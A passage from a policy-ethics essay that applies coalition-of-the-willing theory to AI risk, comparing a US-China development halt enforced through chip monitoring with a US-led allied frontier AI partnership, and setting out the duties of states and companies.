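Members of a rescue coalition usually had no part in the crime they are trying to stop. In AI, the two states whose help matters most, the United States and China, also host the companies that create the danger and gain taxes, jobs and influence from them. They also have the greatest capacity to reduce the risk. Miller's grounds for singling out a responsible state, which often conflict in a humanitarian crisis, therefore mostly apply to the same two states here.

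States that host companies building risky AI systems morally owe the rest of the world more than help, because they are allowing those companies to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Similarly, a state whose factories poison a river that crosses its border must stop them whether or not the countries downstream form a coalition. International law contains a related idea. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states, though it is unsettled whether building a risky AI system is such an act.

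A country that stops building a dangerous AI system can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if its rival continues. Suppose that an American and a Chinese project each carry an independent 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If the Americans stop and the Chinese continue, it is 5 per cent, so stopping alone removes almost half the danger. The usual defence of continuing, that the rival will build the system anyway, works only if the two dangers overlap almost completely, so that whatever would go wrong in one project would go wrong in the other anyway.

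Race pressure weakens the defence further, because each project cuts corners to stay ahead of the other. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that justifies racing by pointing to China may help cause China to race. The defence is stronger for refusing a permanent halt than for refusing a safety rule. A government could reasonably refuse to give up a decisive military technology while its rival kept working on it, provided it had offered to stop if the rival did.

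### Companies

The coalitions Erskine discusses consist mainly of states because states have armies. Companies, however, hold the capacity to build frontier AI, and they fit her five conditions for an institutional moral agent far better than any coalition does. A developer has a board that can overrule a director, staff who carry out decisions and an identity that survives changes of personnel. It can therefore have duties of its own, and the lack of a government instruction to be careful does not excuse it.

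The heads of several AI developers have described the danger themselves. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Musk's reason is another case of the excuse from others' unwillingness, and the same test applies. A company that says it would stop if its rivals did should say exactly what it would stop, invite them to match it and support laws that would bind them all. A company that lobbies against such laws cannot use this excuse.

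Companies also have less freedom to act than states. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, notes in the study of AI institutions discussed below that companies face pressure from competitors, shareholders and limited cash. They still have duties despite these pressures, but governments can make those duties much easier to carry out by binding every developer to the same rule, so that caution no longer puts a company at a commercial disadvantage.

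### Restraint that has to last

A rescue succeeds once the killing stops and the population is safe, but a halt to AI development has to be maintained. Scher and colleagues expect the halt they propose to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades, and it could fail at any time. Members of a coalition of the willing can leave whenever they like. If one leaves in the ninth year, the others have lost nine years of development and may face the same race with less warning.

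The members would also need to check on one another, which soldiers sharing a battlefield hardly need to do. Scher and colleagues propose doing so by monitoring computer chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

1. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones need neither.
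3. Intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips, and the members track new ones from the factory.
4. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.
5. Inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop devices on the chips themselves that can report how people use them.
6. The members also ban some research into better training methods, since these could produce dangerous systems without more computing power.

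The limits are strict. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the ceiling. The sixth rule is the hardest to check because a researcher can work on a new idea with only a laptop, whereas a chip farm uses enough electricity to be noticed. The designers rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and admit that better methods could make their agreement less effective.

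Checking chips also addresses only part of China's objection. It reveals less than handing over a model would, but on-site inspectors may still learn things that the chips' owners want to hide.

A technical idea called multiparty control would make it harder for a member to break away. Chips equipped for it would begin a large training run only after every party had approved the run with a cryptographic signature. Each party could therefore veto the others' training on those chips, including training by a party that had announced its withdrawal. Coalitions of the willing normally have no such way to stop a member from acting on its own, though the group still could not compel a member to act.

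Inspections, chip registers and shared devices need permanent staff. A duty to restrain AI development is therefore a duty to form a coalition that founds an organisation and hands the work to it. Erskine already attaches lasting duties of this kind to rescue, alongside the emergency response, but in AI they make up most of the task.

### Two designs and whom they burden

The two most developed proposals for a group of states have nearly opposite aims. One is the halt led by the United States and China. The other, from Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies would build frontier AI together. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs. The paper also describes an international agency and an agreement on chips.

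| | Halt led by the United States and China | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe | Build frontier AI in one secure project |
| Who decides | An Executive Council, at first the two leaders | The United States, after consulting its partners |
| Burden on the United States | Loses its lead and admits inspectors | Pays the largest part and shares some access |
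| Burden on China | Stops its own projects and admits inspectors | Has no part in the project and faces a stronger rival |
| Burden on American allies | Accept limits on chips and research | Contribute money, chips, energy and skilled people |
| Burden on everyone else | Accept the same limits, under threat of sanctions | Live with the risk and have no say |

The halt puts its heaviest burdens on the two states that do most to create the danger, which seems fair. But it freezes the position of countries that have not yet developed the technology, and gives them no vote. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the agreement can adapt quickly, though they allow other powerful states to join the council later. A two-member council that decides by majority could not overrule either leader. A smaller country could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to the safe uses of AI, and a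 date for reviewing the council's membership, before it accepted limits that the council can change without it. The plan also allows the members to disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. If that meant bombing a data centre, the coalition would need the same justification as any vigilante coalition, and the danger would be much harder to prove than a massacre.

Belfield compares his proposed partnership with a private project and a purely American one. He ranks it best on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He argues that allies would demand information and could withdraw, which would make reckless decisions less likely, and that a project involving several governments could hardly plan a secret attack on China. A clear lead would also give the project time to test its systems properly. In return for this influence, the allies would help pay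 for the largest computing clusters, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, although the clusters would be in the United States and Washington would have the last word. Britain and Canada helped build the atomic bomb, but the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets with them after the war.

The allies have some leverage because the United States needs their chips, energy and engineers. Belfield imagines them threatening to build a rival project if Washington excludes them, but he doubts the threat is credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection.

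*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2025) contrasts this kind of plan, in which a group of democracies reaches superintelligence first, with cooperation that includes China. It argues that the race defeats its own purpose. Rendall and colleagues give one reason, which is that a rival that saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself might risk even nuclear war to prevent a decisive American advantage. Belfield replies that evidence from a joint project could reassure China. That is reasonable in ordinary times but much less convincing once China sees such rapid improvement.

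Erskine's argument supports a duty to join the halt more directly than a duty to join the partnership, since the halt's purpose is to remove the danger. It can support a duty to join the partnership only if companies or governments would otherwise build the same systems less carefully. Belfield assumes that somebody will build them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist. If a halt is impossible, an ally might do some good by joining the partnership and pressing for caution from inside. But a government that joins because a halt is impossible should first have tried to make one possible. By contributing money and engineers, it also becomes one of the states that create the risk.

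### What states should do now

A state without leading AI developers has no duty to halt development that it has no power to stop. Its first task is to make a specific offer, such as a promise to require independent tests of every frontier model sold there if four other countries do the same. It should also refuse to become what Belfield calls a compute haven, a country that attracts data centres by leaving them unregulated. This may be its most expensive obligation, because data centres bring investment and a country that turns them away may lose them to a neighbour. It would lose less if its neighbours agreed to do the same.

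These states can also prepare for when the great powers become willing. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft treaties that governments could adopt quickly, red lines agreed in advance, safety institutes with the authority to act in an emergency, and private channels between officials and experts. Finland and Norway would not need American permission to write such a treaty with Kenya and Singapore. Drafting it would take some officials' time, but if a crisis comes, they will have a text ready before the United States and China write one without them.

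Poor countries have a less demanding duty to help form a coalition to govern AI than rich ones, since they have fewer experts and need the technology more. They can still report incidents and say what terms they would accept.

The United States and China each have duties that don't depend on what other countries do. Each should require its developers to submit to independent tests, protect employees who report danger and have a way to shut a system down. Neither can use the other's inaction as an excuse, because these measures reduce the risk even if only one country takes them, and taking them need not mean losing the lead in AI.

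Each state is obliged to offer to stop, or at least to slow down, on terms the other could verify, and to take the other's offer seriously, but neither is obliged to stop alone and indefinitely. They could make these offers in the dialogue they announced in September 2026. They could begin modestly, for example by telling each other where their largest groups of AI chips are and letting a few inspectors count them. The count would not prove that either side was keeping its promises, but without it neither could check a larger promise later.
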